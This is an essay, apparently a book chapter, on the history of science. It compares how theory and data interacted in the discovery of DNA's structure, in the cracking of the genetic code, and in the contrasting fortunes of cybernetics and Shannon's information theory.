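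Franklin saw little point in building models before there were measurements good enough to choose between them. She had found that DNA takes two forms, a drier A form and a wetter B form. She concentrated on the A form because its X-ray photographs had more and sharper spots, and she and her student Raymond Gosling spent months calculating distances between atoms from the strengths of those spots. This was a sound choice by the standards of crystallography, but the simpler B pattern showed a helix much more plainly, and for part of 1952 she doubted that the A form was a helix at all. By early 1953 she had returned to the B form and was close to a two-chain structure with the phosphates outside, but she had not found how the bases pair.

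Pauling's model, finished at the end of 1952, also had three chains with the phosphates in the middle. He had worked from old photographs that mixed the two forms. To stop the phosphates repelling each other, he had left hydrogen atoms attached to them, but DNA is an acid and loses those hydrogens in water. Watson and Crick read a draft in January 1953 and saw the mistake at once.

A few days later Wilkins showed Watson one of Franklin's photographs of the B form, without her knowledge, and Crick soon read a report containing more of her measurements. Together these left few possible structures. The bases were 0.34 nanometres apart and the helix repeated every 3.4 nanometres, so there were ten bases per turn. The helix was about 2 nanometres wide along its whole length. Crick inferred from the symmetry Franklin reported that it had two chains running in opposite directions.

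Watson first tried pairing each base with another of the same kind. Jerry Donohue, a chemist who shared an office with Watson and Crick, told him that his textbook showed some hydrogen atoms in the wrong places. Crick objected that like-with-like pairing did not explain why the biochemist Erwin Chargaff had found as much A as T and as much G as C in every species he examined. Human DNA, for example, is 30 per cent A, 30 per cent T, 20 per cent G and 20 per cent C (Minchin and Lodge, *Understanding biochemistry*, 2019). After correcting the hydrogens, Watson shuffled cardboard shapes of the bases and saw that A joined to T is as wide as G joined to C. That pairing fitted the helix's constant width, the chemistry and Chargaff's ratios. It also suggested that each chain could serve as a template for a new partner. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl confirmed this in 1958 by growing bacteria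 on heavy nitrogen, moving them to ordinary nitrogen, and finding that the next generation's DNA was half heavy.

Three wrong models each failed within days or weeks because somebody nearby knew a fact that contradicted them. Watson and Crick could therefore guess without losing much time when they were wrong. For most of the period, Franklin had the best data but was unwilling to guess from them, while Pauling, who had the most experience with models, lacked the data.

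### Gamow's diamonds

The structure of DNA raised a question that a theorist could state without knowing any biology. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and cells build them from the same 20 kinds. If the order of bases in DNA determines the order of amino acids, how do four kinds of base specify 20 kinds of amino acid? The cosmologist George Gamow, known for his work on the Big Bang, read the 1953 paper that June and wrote to Watson and Crick, whom he had never met. According to *The Roots of Bioinformatics* (Searls, 2010), he proposed treating a chromosome's DNA as a long number written in base four. Crick later said approvingly that this version of the problem was "not cluttered up with a lot of unnecessary chemical details".

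A single base can distinguish 4 amino acids and a pair can distinguish 16, so a code for 20 amino acids needs at least three bases for each, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible triplets. Gamow proposed that amino acids settled directly into diamond-shaped hollows along the double helix. Fry (2022), in *Crick's Adaptor Hypothesis and the Discovery of Transfer RNA*, explains that the bases around each hollow were supposed to give it a shape that fitted one kind of amino acid. Two corners of the diamond were a base pair, either A with T or G with C. The other two could each hold any of the four bases, which makes ten combinations if their order doesn't matter, so there were 2 × 10 = 20 kinds of hollow.

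Neighbouring diamonds shared bases, which made this an overlapping code. In an overlapping triplet code, the sequence ABCD contains two words, ABC and BCD, so one amino acid restricts which can come next. Four bases in a row can occur in 4⁴ = 256 ways, but 20 amino acids can form 20 × 20 = 400 ordered pairs of neighbours, so at least 144 of those pairs could never appear in any protein. Frederick Sanger had just determined the first amino-acid sequences, and Crick concluded from them that the code probably did not overlap.

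In 1957 Sydney Brenner, a South African biologist who had joined Crick in Cambridge, ruled out all overlapping triplet codes, assuming that all organisms use the same code. In such a code, only four triplets can follow any given triplet, because each shares two bases with the next. An amino acid that is followed by more than four different amino acids in known proteins must therefore have more than one triplet. Brenner added up the triplets needed for all 20 amino acids and got more than the 64 that exist. Mutations later provided further evidence against overlapping codes. Crick, Barnett and colleagues (1961) noted in *General Nature of the Genetic Code for Proteins* that if the code overlapped, changing one base should usually alter three amino acids in a row, but chemically induced mutants of tobacco mosaic virus usually had only one altered amino acid.

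Gamow kept the subject going by founding the RNA Tie Club, named after the chemical relative of DNA that many people suspected of carrying DNA's instructions to the place where cells make proteins. (RNA has the base uracil, U, where DNA has T.) The club had 20 members, one for each amino acid, and four honorary members for the bases. *The Genetic Code* (Tamura 2016) records that each member got a tie with a picture of RNA and a gold pin with the abbreviation of an amino acid, which for Crick was tyrosine. The members were biochemists, physicists and mathematicians who sent each other informal notes. *'Genetic Coding' Reconsidered* (Stegmann 2015) lists 16 different schemes that somebody called a code between 1953 and 1958. In the physicist Edward Teller's scheme, each amino acid depended on two bases and on the amino acid before it.

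Crick refuted Gamow's diamond code, but he also wrote that without Gamow the problem would have been neglected. Although wrong, the code was specific enough for Crick to test against Sanger's amino acid sequences.

### The adaptor

In early 1955 Crick circulated his criticisms to the club in a note called "On Degenerate Templates and the Adaptor Hypothesis". His main complaint was chemical. Some amino acids differ only in the shape of a small oily side chain, and nothing on the surface of DNA or RNA could distinguish them. "Where are the knobby hydrophobic surfaces to distinguish valine from leucine and isoleucine?" he asked. Nucleic acids instead have a pattern of sites for hydrogen bonds, the weak attractions that also hold base pairs together.

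So he proposed that an enzyme joins each amino acid to a small adaptor molecule, probably made of a few bases, and that the adaptor pairs with the matching bases on the template. The amino acid itself would never touch the template. There would be at least 20 adaptors, and 20 enzymes to load them.

All of this was essentially right. Paul Zamecnik and Mahlon Hoagland, at Harvard and the Massachusetts General Hospital, were finding the molecules at about the same time, without having heard of the hypothesis. Zamecnik had begun by asking whether cancerous and normal tissue make protein at different rates. To find out, his laboratory developed a cell-free system, a liquid extract of broken cells that still joins amino acids into protein. They then separated the extract into its parts to see which were necessary, and found first the loading enzymes and then a small RNA that carries amino acids,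 now called transfer RNA.

Fry finds that the successful prediction had little influence on working scientists. Watson wrote back that he disliked adaptors. Crick presented the idea in London in 1956, and Brenner recalled 58 years later that biochemists in the audience objected that they would already have found 20 such enzymes if they existed. That summer Crick described adaptors at a conference that Zamecnik attended but left early. Crick learned of transfer RNA only in January 1957, and he doubted that it was his adaptor because it was much bigger than he had imagined. Biologists would have discovered transfer RNA at about the same time if Crick had never written the note.

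### Twenty words without commas

The adaptor hypothesis made the coding problem harder in some ways. Gamow's hollows would have explained why particular bases go with particular amino acids. If adaptors do the matching, any triplet could stand for any amino acid, and chemistry doesn't help to find out which one.

Another question was where each triplet begins. A run of bases such as GACCUGCUA can be read as GAC CUG CUA, but starting one base late gives ACC UGC and so on. In May 1956 Crick and two theoretical chemists, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel, took this up in *Comma-less Codes*, a note for the Tie Club. They mentioned two possible solutions. The cell might start at one end of the template and fill each position in order, or the code might use only certain triplets, chosen so that a reading in the wrong place always produces nonsense. They developed the second, which suited the way they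 pictured protein synthesis, though they had no evidence for or against the first. Stegmann classes their scheme as one in which the amino acids line up on the template all at once, so each adaptor would have to find a correct position without reference to the start.

How many amino acids could such a code specify? Suppose UUU meant something. Two of that amino acid in a row would be written UUUUUU, and an adaptor could settle on the second, third and fourth bases as easily as on the first three. The four triplets that repeat one base are therefore out, which leaves 60. Now suppose ACG is a word. Written twice it gives ACGACG, which also contains CGA and GAC, so neither of those can be a word. The 60 remaining triplets fall into groups of three that are rotations of each other, and a code can use at most one from each group:

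(64 − 4) / 3 = 20.

This is only an upper limit, since words chosen from different groups could still interfere with each other. Crick and the two chemists showed that 20 is attainable by constructing an example. The four bases are numbered 1 to 4, and a triplet is allowed if its middle base has a higher number than the first and at least as high a number as the last. There are 2 such triplets with base 2 in the middle, 6 with base 3 and 12 with base 4, which makes 20. When any two words are side by side, a misreading that starts at the first word's second base has that word's last base in the middle, which is never higher than the base before it. A misreading that starts at the third base has the next word's first base in the middle, which is always lower than the base after it. Both misreadings break the rule, so neither can produce a word.

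The argument explained why there are exactly 20 amino acids, which nobody else had done convincingly, and it needed almost no chemistry and no adjustable quantity. Delbrück was interested enough to write a paper on such codes in 1958 with the mathematicians Solomon Golomb and Lloyd Welch. Brian Hayes remarks in *Ode to the Code* that some of the theorists' inventions were so ingenious that the real code was a slight disappointment.

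A match of this kind is strong evidence only if wrong theories seldom produce it, and by 1956 they were producing it regularly. Gamow's diamonds had given 20, and so had a later scheme by Gamow and the biologist Martynas Yčas. In the later scheme, words did not overlap and the order of bases within a triplet made no difference, which leaves 4 combinations with all three bases the same, 12 with two the same and 4 with all different. These two codes and the one in the 1956 note contradict each other, so at least two of the three had reached 20 by accident. The theorists also knew they wanted 20, so they would have had little reason to circulate a scheme that gave 17 or 23. The 1956 note refers to 20 as "the magic number" and says that others had already offered explanations for it.

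All these theorists also assumed that the surplus of triplets, 64 for 20 amino acids, needed explaining. Searls suggests that Gamow almost recoiled from the extra triplets. But there was no obvious reason for 44 of them to be meaningless, and by the late 1950s there was some evidence that they weren't. The proportions of the four bases vary greatly between bacterial species, while the proportions of amino acids in their proteins vary only moderately. This is difficult to explain if each amino acid has exactly one triplet, but easy if most have several, because two species can then encode similar proteins with different bases.

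Crick and his co-authors had been careful about what they claimed. On the title page they quoted Francis Bacon's warning that nature is subtler than argument, and in the last sentence they wrote that the result might conceivably have some biological importance but "in any case it makes a nice problem".

### Poly-U

Marshall Nirenberg, a young biochemist at the US National Institutes of Health, did not belong to the Tie Club. He and Heinrich Matthaei, a visiting researcher from Germany, were trying to find out what a cell-free system needs to make protein. Their March 1961 paper, *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli upon RNA Prepared from Ribosomes*, reports that their system hardly worked without added RNA from ribosomes, the particles on which cells assemble proteins.

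Nirenberg and Matthaei (1961) published the full account that October as *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli upon Naturally Occurring...* They ground up *E. coli* with a fine abrasive, spun out the debris, added an enzyme that destroys DNA and incubated the extract for 40 minutes. The treated extract made very little protein by itself, so any it made afterwards would be due to what they added. Each test mixture contained an energy source and one amino acid labelled with radioactive carbon. They then precipitated the protein with acid, washed it and measured its radioactivity.

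Natural RNA worked, especially RNA from tobacco mosaic virus, which raised the count from 42 to 872. To rule out that any large molecule with the same electric charge would do as well, they tried several others, including a synthetic RNA made only of A, and none had a stimulating effect. They also tried poly-U, a synthetic RNA made only of U. Sharrer, in *Nirenberg's Genetic Code Chart, 1961-66*, dates the decisive run to 27 May 1961, when Matthaei put poly-U into 20 tubes, each with a different radioactive amino acid. Only the tube with phenylalanine became strongly radioactive.

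| Contents of the tube, with radioactive phenylalanine | Counts per minute per mg of protein |
|---|---|
| First experiment: no RNA added | 44 |
| Poly-U | 39,800 |
| Poly-A | 50 |
| Poly-C | 38 |
| Poly-U together with poly-A, which binds to it | 60 |
| Second experiment: poly-U | 29,500 |
| Poly-U, no ribosomes | 52 |
| Poly-U, no energy supply | 83 |
| Poly-U and an enzyme that destroys RNA | 120 |
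| Poly-U and an enzyme that destroys DNA | 27,600 |

Poly-U raised the count about 900-fold. The second experiment showed that the reaction used the same machinery as ordinary protein synthesis and did not depend on DNA. Poly-U had hardly any effect on seventeen other amino acids. The product behaved like a pure chain of phenylalanine, which dissolves in almost nothing except a particular mixture of strong acids.

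Nirenberg and Matthaei pointed out that they did not know how many U's make a word, but the number made no difference to the case against the comma-less code. That code forbids words of three, four or five identical bases, because in a long run of one base nothing shows where a word begins. If words are triplets, UUU means phenylalanine, and UUU was one of the first four triplets the theory ruled out. A note added in proof reported that poly-C produces chains of proline, so a second forbidden triplet also had a meaning.

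Nirenberg announced the result at a congress in Moscow that August, in a 15-minute talk in a small room. According to Tamura, Meselson was there and told Crick, who arranged for Nirenberg to repeat the talk at the end of the meeting.

Matthaei and Nirenberg, who were outside the circle of coding theorists, reached the answer first because the question they were asking had led them to a better extract. Biochemists, they explained in *Cell-Free Protein Synthesis and the Genetic Code*, need simplified systems to study single reactions, and must often start from crude ones. Someone working this way keeps removing and adding ingredients, and synthetic RNA was one more ingredient. Leon Heppel and Maxine Singer, two colleagues at the Institutes, supplied the samples. The coding theorists had defined the problem in a way that left out the chemistry. This allowed physicists to join in, but it also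 meant that few of the theorists had an extract to put poly-U into. Anyone who believed in the comma-less code would also have expected poly-U to produce nothing.

### Reading from a fixed point

By then Crick was doing experiments himself. With Brenner, Leslie Barnett and Richard Watts-Tobin, he was crossing mutants of T4, one of the seven phages in Delbrück's treaty. They used a gene that T4 needs to grow on one strain of *E. coli* but not on another, so they could find a rare phage whose damaged gene worked again by spreading millions of mutants on the first strain and looking for plaques.

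They started from a mutant made with proflavin, a dye that they believed adds or removes single bases. When the mutant recovered, it seldom did so by reversing the original change. Usually a second mutation nearby made the gene work again, although that mutation on its own also disabled the gene.

Their explanation is easiest to follow in a sentence of three-letter words:

SHE SAW HIS OLD DOG EAT

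If an X is added after the first word of SHE SAW HIS OLD DOG EAT and the letters are still read in threes, every later word is spoiled: SHE XSA WHI SOL DDO GEA T. If the H of HIS is also removed, the reading recovers after two bad words: SHE XSA WIS OLD DOG EAT. A protein can often tolerate a few wrong amino acids if they fall in an unimportant part. The researchers labelled the original mutation plus, the mutations that compensated for it minus, and the ones that compensated for those plus again, continuing until they had about eighty mutations.

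The signs let the group predict which combinations of mutations would restore the gene. Two pluses or two minuses should never restore it, and none of the 14 such pairs did. A plus and a minus should restore it unless the shifted stretch between them contains a triplet that can't be read. The group had worked out from earlier crosses where those triplets must lie. They predicted that 19 of 28 new pairs would work and 9 would not, and all 28 came out as predicted. Then they combined three mutations of the same sign. If words have three letters, three additions put the reading back in step with one extra word, whereas four-letter words would require four additions. All six of the triple mutants they tested had a working gene.

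These results are also incompatible with a comma-less code. A cell could find the correct words in such a code from any point, so an added base should spoil only the word or two around it, but it ruined the rest of the gene. The cell starts at one end and reads the bases in threes, a possibility the 1956 note had mentioned and set aside. Crick and colleagues also argued that most triplets must code for an amino acid, because some of the working double mutants had long shifted stretches. If only 20 of the 64 triplets did, the chance of ten shifted triplets in a row all coding for one would be (20/64)¹⁰, or about 1 in 110,000.

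The crosses had shown that three bases, or a multiple of three, code for each amino acid, and poly-U had shown that some number of U's codes for phenylalanine. The Cambridge paper, published in December 1961, combined these results to conclude that UUU is probably the triplet for phenylalanine, and it predicted that the whole code might be solved within a year. Solving it took about five years, mostly in the laboratories of Nirenberg and the chemist Har Gobind Khorana. Of the 64 triplets, 61 stand for amino acids and 3 mean stop.

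### How much the data could rule out

Theory seems to work when data constrain it tightly. The DNA model had to fit a diameter, two spacings, a symmetry, a water content, a set of ratios and structural chemistry, while the comma-less code had to account only for the number 20. There are 21⁶⁴, or roughly 10⁸⁴, ways to assign 64 triplets to 20 amino acids and a stop signal, and knowing that there are 20 amino acids rules out hardly any of them. The theorists narrowed the choice by their taste in codes, which misled them badly. Mathematicians have since counted 408 comma-less codes of the largest size. *Equivalence classes of circular codes induced by permutation groups* (Fayazi, Fimmel and Strüngmann, 2021) reports that the 20 triplets in any one of them would specify at most 13 different amino acids in a real cell.

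Taste may also have been a worse guide to the code than to the helix. The shape of DNA follows from the physics of its atoms, so a researcher could hope to derive it. But Crick suggested in 1968 that the code was a "frozen accident", which took its form in an early common ancestor and could not change afterwards without damaging every protein at once. If so, nobody could have deduced it from general principles.

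The adaptor hypothesis fits the explanation less well, because Crick had no measurements of adaptors. But he knew enough chemistry to rule out the possibility that amino acids recognise bases directly, so something else had to stand between them. He couldn't infer the adaptor's size from the chemistry, and he got it wrong. Fry regards the hypothesis as a rare exception in biology, where predictions about complicated machinery generally fail because some of the parts haven't been discovered yet. The coding theorists were missing such a part, the separate, short-lived RNA that carries the message from DNA. Until about 1960 most of them thought that the RNA of the ribosome carried it, and Crick and Brenner were still struggling with the resulting puzzles in *Some Footnotes on Protein Synthesis* (1959).

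Pauling's failure is harder to explain this simply. The facts that ruled out his model were already known when he built it, and one was elementary chemistry of the kind he had taught a generation of students. Data can constrain a theorist only if they reach him and he checks his work against them. Watson and Crick were no more careful than Pauling, as their first model shows, but they worked a train ride from Franklin and shared an office with Donohue, so someone was more likely to catch their mistakes.

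The proof that a comma-less triplet code can specify at most 20 amino acids is still correct. Mathematicians later studied such codes for their own sake, and since the 1990s some have looked in real genes for a weaker relative, the circular code. In *A role for circular code properties in translation*, Giannerini, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) find that triplets belonging to certain circular codes tend to be the ones that bacteria translate fastest, which might help ribosomes stay in the correct reading frame. Working on the comma-less code in 1956 took only a few people's spare time and forty mimeographed copies. Crick could not yet have tested whether cells read from a fixed start, because the argument that proflavin adds and removes bases came several years later.

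## Cybernetics and information theory: a broad programme and a narrow one

The coding theorists simplified their problem by leaving out the chemistry, but the answer turned out to depend on it. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, also left out a great deal, including what messages mean, from the theory of communication he published in 1948, yet engineers have relied on it ever since. In the same year Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a book in which he tried to leave out very little. The book gave cybernetics its name and made it famous, but few American universities ever taught it, and most of their programmes closed when the founders retired. Wiener and Shannon had reached similar mathematics by different routes, so their fields allow a fairly clean comparison of a broad programme with a narrow one.

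### Purpose as error correction

During the Second World War, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to design a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pilots swerve under fire, so the device had to anticipate what a person would do. The Los Angeles Review of Books describes Wiener in a darkened MIT classroom in 1942, chasing one spotlight with another to imitate a pilot's evasions. He never got the device to work. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the field's founding essay to this failed project.

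Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist at Harvard, wrote *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) with Wiener and Bigelow. Scientists distrusted talk of purpose because it seemed to make a future event the cause of a present one. The three proposed that an object pursues a goal when its remaining distance from the goal controls what it does next. By this definition, a torpedo that homes in on its target pursues a goal, but a clock doesn't, even though somebody made it for a purpose, because its hands aren't moving toward a final position. The definition doesn't require a future event to cause a present one, because the torpedo steers by signals it has already received.

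Engineers call this kind of control negative feedback. The word "cybernetics" comes from the Greek for steersman, and steering a boat shows how feedback can fail. Suppose a boat is 10 degrees off course and each correction removes half the error. The error shrinks to 5 degrees, then 2.5. If each correction is instead two and a half times the error, the boat ends up 15 degrees off on the other side, then 22.5 degrees off on the original side, then nearly 34 degrees off on the other side again. Each correction multiplies the error by 1 − k, where k is the correction divided by the error, so the boat settles on its course only if k is between 0 and 2.

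Rosenblueth and colleagues recognised the same growing swings in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. A patient looks normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Physiologists could test that claim, but much of the essay is a scheme for classifying behaviour. They admitted that their definition of purpose was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but kept the concept because they found it useful.

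Also in 1943, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, a self-taught logician of about twenty, published a paper that treated the brain as a logical machine. Their model neuron is either on or off. At each tick of a clock it fires if enough of the neurons connected to it fired at the previous tick and no inhibiting neuron did. A neuron that needs both of its two inputs to fire computes "A and B". If either input is enough, it computes "A or B", and an inhibiting input supplies "not". Every statement in elementary logic combines these three operations, so some network of such neurons can compute it. A loop of neurons that keep one another firing can also act as a memory. Real neurons do not share a clock, and McCulloch and Pitts knew they were simplifying.

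McCulloch's *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* later described what the two lines of work had in common. He wrote that the problem in both organisms and machines was one of signals in closed paths, and that these paths carried information, regardless of the energy involved.

### The Macy conferences and the homeostat

Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) extended these ideas to what its subtitle called "control and communication in the animal and the machine", and also discussed society. The book contained a lot of difficult mathematics but sold more than 22,000 copies by the end of 1949, according to Technology and Society.

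The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation paid for ten conferences in New York between 1946 and 1953, all chaired by McCulloch. *A Brief History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) lists Wiener, Bigelow, the mathematician John von Neumann and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson among the participants. They hoped to find one theory of regulation for nervous systems, machines and societies. The American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* notes that no proceedings were published for the first five meetings, which were by most accounts the liveliest.

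In the later transcripts, the members often argue about words. Everyone accepted that a digital quantity changes in steps and an analogue one changes continuously, but they could not agree on which kind the brain uses, or on what would count as digital in a living thing. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider ended one such discussion by saying, "We will use the words as best we can." McCulloch, the chairman, wrote a *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences*. The most notable agreement in it is that the members had come to know one another better and learned to fight fair.

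At the ninth conference, in 1952, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby presented a machine he called the homeostat, which he had built partly from military surplus. It had four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet carrying a wire that dipped into a trough of water. Each unit sent out a current that depended on how far its magnet had turned from the centre, and the currents passed through coils in the other units and pushed their magnets. When Ashby nudged a magnet, it would return to the centre and all four would come to rest under some settings of the connections, but under others the magnets would push one another further and further out.

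Ashby had the machine adjust its own connections, whereas an engineer would have adjusted them by hand. He gave each unit a rotary switch with 25 positions, whose electrical settings he had taken from a published table of random numbers. Whenever a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and the switch moved on, and it kept moving until the magnet came back. The four switches together offered 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations, and the machine kept changing until it reached a stable one.

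Ashby tested the homeostat by reversing the connection in one unit that fed back into itself, so that the current pushed the magnet away from the centre. The switch moved once and the new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth succeeded. He also joined two magnets with a glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The machine settled into a combination that was stable with the fibre in place and became unstable when he removed it. An automatic pilot wired backwards will roll an aeroplane over, whereas a homeostat wired backwards would change its own wiring until the plane levelled out.

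Wiener called the idea "one of the great philosophical contributions of the present day" (Haug 2016, *The Thinking Machine*). Ashby thought animals learn as the homeostat does, by trying things until one works. A rat on an electrified grid jumps, squeals and bites until it happens to press the pedal that stops the shocks. But any device that keeps changing until the trouble stops would behave like this, so the resemblance is weak evidence about brains, just as the number 20 was weak evidence for a genetic code. The rat also learned to go straight to the pedal after about ten trials, while the homeostat kept no record of settings that had worked and had to search again.

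Random search also becomes hopeless as a system grows. If a machine has 100 parts, each with an even chance of being right on any try, and all of them must be right at once, it would need about 2¹⁰⁰ tries. At one try per second, that would take far longer than the age of the universe. Ashby knew this and proposed that large systems adapt in sections that seldom disturb one another. But he had no task on which someone else could show that they had built a better homeostat.

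### Shannon's question

Shannon asked how fast a sender can transmit messages over an unreliable channel, such as a crackling telephone line, if the receiver must recover them with almost no errors. He ignored what the messages meant and treated each one as a choice from a list of possibilities. For example, the result of a coin toss takes one bit to report, whether or not heads is the signal to attack at dawn.

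If some possibilities are more likely than others, the receiver is less uncertain to begin with and needs less information on average. Shannon measured this uncertainty by the entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possibility, and the sum runs over all of them. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. For a coin that lands heads 89 per cent of the time, the formula gives 0.15 bits for the heads term and 0.35 for the tails term, or 0.50 in total. With a suitable code, the results of a thousand tosses of this coin can therefore be recorded in about 500 bits.

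A channel's capacity is the largest average amount, in bits per use, by which the received signal can reduce the receiver's uncertainty about what the sender sent. Suppose a channel carries ones and zeros and flips each with a probability of 11 per cent. To recover the original from 1,000 received bits, the receiver would need to know which ones the channel had flipped. The flips behave like tosses of the biased coin, so describing them takes about 500 bits. That leaves about 500 bits for the message, so the capacity is 1 − 0.50, or half a bit per use.

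The obvious way to deal with noise is to repeat each bit. If the sender transmits every bit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, an error gets through only when the channel flips at least two of the three copies.

| Method, on a channel that flips 11% of bits | Message bits per bit sent | Message bits received wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| No coding | 1 | 11% |
| Each bit sent three times | 0.33 | 3.4% |
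| Each bit sent five times | 0.20 | 1.1% |
| Best possible codes, in Shannon's theorem | Anything below 0.5 | As close to 0% as the engineer likes |

Shannon proved that at any rate below a line's capacity, some code makes errors as rare as an engineer wants, and that above capacity no code can. Near-perfect reliability therefore doesn't require slowing transmission almost to zero, as an engineer would expect from the first three rows.

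To see why, suppose a sender wants to fit a 4,500-bit message into a block of 10,000 bits. There are 2⁴⁵⁰⁰ possible messages. The sender assigns each one a codeword of 10,000 random bits and gives the receiver the list. The channel will flip about 1,100 bits, so the receiver looks for a codeword that differs from the received block in no more than 1,250 places. The channel flips more than 1,250 bits in only about one block in a million, so the right codeword is nearly always within that limit.

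A wrong codeword is rarely within 1,250 flips of the received block. Only about 2⁵⁴³⁶ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible blocks are that close, so any particular wrong codeword has a chance of about 2⁻⁴⁵⁶⁴ of being among them. There are 2⁴⁵⁰⁰ codewords, so the chance that any wrong one is that close is at most about 2⁻⁶⁴, or less than one in 10¹⁹. Longer blocks make both kinds of failure even rarer.

Nobody could build this, since the receiver would have to search a list of 2⁴⁵⁰⁰ entries. Shannon had proved that good codes exist without saying how to find a practical one. His paper did include a modest example by his colleague Richard Hamming, which adds three check bits to every four bits of message. If the channel flips one of the seven bits, the pattern of failed checks shows which one.

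Engineers took 45 years to get close to the limit. In about 1960 Robert Gallager at MIT invented codes with many simple checks, each on a few bits, but computers were too slow to use them well and most people forgot them. Integrated circuits later made more elaborate decoding cheap enough for compact discs. In 1993 Claude Berrou and his colleagues in France presented turbo codes, in which two decoders repeatedly exchange their best guesses about each bit. The codes needed only about 12 per cent more signal power than the theoretical minimum, and some specialists at first assumed there was a mistake. Researchers then rediscovered Gallager's codes, which did as well or better. In 2009 Erdal Arıkan proved that another family, polar codes, reaches capacity on channels like the one above with a decoder that an ordinary computer can run.

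Throughout those decades, anyone with a new code could calculate how far it fell short of capacity, and a rival could not dispute the figure. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, judged that Shannon had clarified the communication engineer's problem about as much as anyone could. He credited later researchers with the practical coding schemes but thought Shannon's way of looking at the problem mattered most.

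The comma-less code also came with a correct proof, but nothing required cells to meet its assumptions. Engineers could build equipment that met Shannon's assumptions closely enough, and could measure the noise on a telephone line. His narrow question was a good choice partly because it concerned man-made systems.

### The bandwagon

Information theory soon became more popular than its uses justified. A 1953 article in *Fortune* compared it with relativity and quantum theory, according to *TMI*, a chapter of Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman's biography of Shannon. Shannon had read a draft and unsuccessfully asked the journalist to tone down the comparison. Other people applied the theory to birdsong, and *TMI* notes that mentioning information theory was often a quick way to get research money. Pierce thought most papers published on information theory up to 1950 had nothing to do with Shannon's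 work.

In 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the radio engineers' professional group on information theory, asked its members whether they should extend their interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics. Shannon replied in 1956 with an editorial called "The Bandwagon". He thought his theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments" and warned that the field's prosperity could collapse overnight once people saw that a few exciting words did not solve all their problems. He wrote that the core of the subject was a branch of mathematics, and that its results might not be relevant to psychology or economics.

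Shannon expected many of his concepts to prove useful in those fields, but only after a "slow tedious process of hypothesis and experimental verification". Translating the words into a new subject could not replace that work. He asked his own colleagues to publish fewer and better papers. Soni and Goodman think the editorial had the effect he wanted, though they give no figures. Some of the wider uses eventually worked. For example, engineers train language models to predict text by minimising cross-entropy, a close relative of Shannon's measure.

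Shannon could easily make modest claims for his theory because he had a theorem that a large company needed. A cyberneticist who stopped claiming to cover brains and societies as well as machines would have been left with control engineering, which already existed.

### Why cybernetics faded

In a 1968 paper, Mead wrote that she and the others had hoped for a language that would let people from different disciplines work together on complex human problems, but instead "the whole thing fragmented". Umpleby, who studied at the main American centre for cybernetics and later became president of the American Society for Cybernetics, suggests that it never came together at all. The participants stayed in their home disciplines and never agreed on fundamentals.

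Historians emphasise different causes for the decline of cybernetics. In *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), Ronald Kline argues that it declined partly because of its own success. Words such as "feedback" and "information" passed into ordinary speech, so nobody needed the field to use them, while its associations with science fiction and the counterculture put academics off. In "A Coming of (Information) Age Story", a review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, David Auerbach also takes from it a simpler explanation, that the leading figures died and younger researchers had less sympathy for the programme. Wiener died in 1964, McCulloch and Pitts in 1969 and Ashby in 1972.

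Heims (1991), in *The Cybernetics Group*, concentrated on the social scientists at the Macy conferences. He first tried to assess what each had contributed to their discipline but gave up, partly because much of the work did not convince him as science and partly because his study "simply would not cohere". He made progress only when he studied the participants' conversations and how elite groups influence what is considered important in a field. Geoffrey Bowker, another historian, described how cyberneticists borrowed authority from one another's disciplines. A biologist could support a bold claim by pointing to engineering, and vice versa. This helped cybernetics spread, but it is a poor way to find mistakes, because each side relies on work it can't easily check.

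Cybernetics also had weak institutions. Pickering's history of British cybernetics stresses how much of the work went on outside universities, and Ashby's notebooks, which ran to 7,189 pages, began as a pastime. In the United States, a lunch club of people from government and industry founded the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964, largely because Soviet planners were interested in the subject and the US government feared a "cybernetics gap". The society lost a dispute with the publisher of its journal, and some members set up a rival organisation that lasted a few years. The main American centre, Heinz von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, lost its support in the early 1970s, when the Mansfield Amendment barred military funding for research without a military purpose. Much earlier, Wiener had broken off relations with McCulloch and Pitts, which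 ended the field's most promising collaboration.

Artificial intelligence was meanwhile a rival to cybernetics. John McCarthy, who organised the 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name, chose the name partly to avoid association with cybernetics. In a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, he recalls that he thought cybernetics' concentration on analogue feedback was misguided, and that he wanted neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to have to argue with him. McCarthy and his colleagues proposed to write programs for general-purpose computers, whereas Ashby and others had built special machines. ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded McCarthy's group generously. Licklider, the psychologist who had cut short the argument about "digital", ran the agency's computing office.

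Mead called the movement fragmented before the Mansfield Amendment took effect and before the society's quarrels of the 1970s, so these can explain why cybernetics did not recover but not why it fragmented. The deaths also came late. Delbrück had moved on from phage by the early 1950s, and the field continued without him because dozens of people had by then learned the same techniques on the same seven viruses. The Macy group met for seven years without acquiring comparable shared techniques or objects of study. A mathematician, an anthropologist and a psychiatrist could all find feedback in their own material, but no result from one of them could show that another was wrong.

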